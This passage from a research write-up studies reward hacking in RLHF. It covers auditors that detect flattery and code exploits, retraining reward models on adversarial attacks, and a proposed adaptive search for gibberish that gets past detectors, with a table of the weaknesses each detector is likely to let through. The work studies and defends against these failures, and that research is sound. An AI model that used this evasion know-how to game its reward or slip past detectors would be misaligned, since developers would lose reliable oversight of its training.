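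The experiment offers little evidence about gibberish. The hacker's KL penalty is meant to keep it from writing degenerate text, so the auditor's data presumably consisted mostly of fluent exploits. Even among fluent exploits, detection didn't always transfer from one type to another. An auditor trained on flattery or padding detected the other with an AUROC of about 0.76, but when either the training or the test involved code, the AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.62. Gibberish probably differs from flattery at least as much as code does. The auditor also takes only $h$ as input, so it has the same blind spot as the distance tests.

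Multiplying the reward by the square of the auditor's rating creates a further difficulty for reward models trained on comparisons. The Skywork model's scores average 43.78 for gibberish and 17.48 for GPT-5's answers. If the auditor rated the answers 0.89, the gibberish would still score higher whenever its own rating was above 0.56. The result also depends on where zero lies, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine. If we subtract 20 from every score, GPT-5's answers average −2.52, and the gate changes that to −2.0. Random strings average −23.42, but if the auditor rates them 0.1, the gate raises them to −0.23, above GPT-5's answers. When a score is negative, a lower rating raises it more. The rewards that Beigi and colleagues report seem to lie between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem, but a developer with a different reward model would have to rescale its scores first.

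### Retraining the reward model on attacks

A developer can correct the reward model itself instead of adding a detector. Bukharin and colleagues built their Adv-RM attack for this purpose. For each successful attack, they paired the adversarial response with an ordinary one that scored above average, and labelled the ordinary one preferred. The attack succeeded so often that they didn't need people to check the labels.

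They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model, added the responses that fooled it and trained again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them.

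With the retrained reward model, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model, according to language model judges. The best policy was only slightly better in the synthetic experiments, so the main benefit was that the decline came later. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%.

Two rounds of attack and retraining raised the total compute from 224 GPU-hours, for ordinary RLHF, to 672. Ordinary RLHF trains one reward model and one policy, and each round adds another of both. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 32 GPU-hours, and training a policy took 192.

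The longer training runs are better evidence than the failed attack, because the policies in them were not searching for disagreement between reward models. The attack used the same method that supplied the training examples. That method can't find errors that both of its reward models share, so retraining never corrects them.

The auditor experiments support the same conclusion. Retraining with Adv-RM lowered flattery only from 67.6% to 47.6%, and Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining flattery to biases that the reward models had learned from the same data. Retraining on responses from the hacker, which needed no second reward model, lowered it more, to 43.1%.

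TOMPA needs no second reward model either, so its strings could serve as training examples for errors that Adv-RM misses. Labelling them would be easy, since any sensible answer is better. But the reward model might learn to reject only that kind of string, and an attacker could start again with a different shuffle of the vocabulary. A convincing test would be to retrain the reward model on strings from several shuffles and then attack it using a new shuffle.

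### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study found so far, from 2026 or earlier, tests whether an adaptive search can get gibberish past an energy score, a density estimate or ensemble disagreement on a language reward model. Policies have been trained with the distance penalty for InfoRM or the token test of Dai and colleagues in their objective, but those policies started from fluent text and were not set up to search for gibberish. Zhang and colleagues did search for gibberish, but without a detector.

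Combining the two would not take new methods. Researchers could start with one of the Skywork models and set each detector's threshold so that it flags 5% of good answers from several sources. They would first run the detectors on TOMPA's existing strings, which is a fixed test. Then they would repeat the search with a reward that includes the detector:

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,D(x,y)-\tau\big)$$

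This leaves the reward unchanged when a string passes the detector and otherwise lowers it according to how far the string is over the threshold, so the search can favour the failures that came closest to passing. The main result would be the share of strings that both pass the detector and score higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. People would need to confirm that a sample of these strings is still gibberish, because a good detector might push the search back to readable text, which would count in the detector's favour.

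The weaknesses of each detector suggest what the search would look for:

| Detector | Gibberish most likely to pass |
|---|---|
| Energy score | Anything with a high reward |
| Perplexity | Repetitive or otherwise predictable strings |
| Mahalanobis distance | Strings whose internal state resembles that of ordinary answers |
| Ensemble disagreement | Strings that every member overrates by a similar amount |

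The energy score should fail even if the optimiser doesn't adapt to it, and perplexity alone looks nearly as weak. It is much harder to predict whether distance or disagreement would fail. Even if some gibberish can pass either one, it may be too rare for a search to find, and a combination of distance and perplexity would be even harder to pass.

Bukharin and colleagues used 192 GPU-hours for each attack policy. At that rate, attacking four detectors with five values of $\lambda$ each would take 3,840 GPU-hours, plus the compute to train the ensemble. Trying several values is essential because the weight mattered so much in the attack on TriScore. The starting point also matters. An untrained attack policy writes strings that score far below ordinary answers, and if the penalty is large, the search may keep reducing the detector's penalty without ever reaching high rewards. Starting from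 a policy that already writes high-scoring gibberish would avoid this, since the search would only have to learn evasion.
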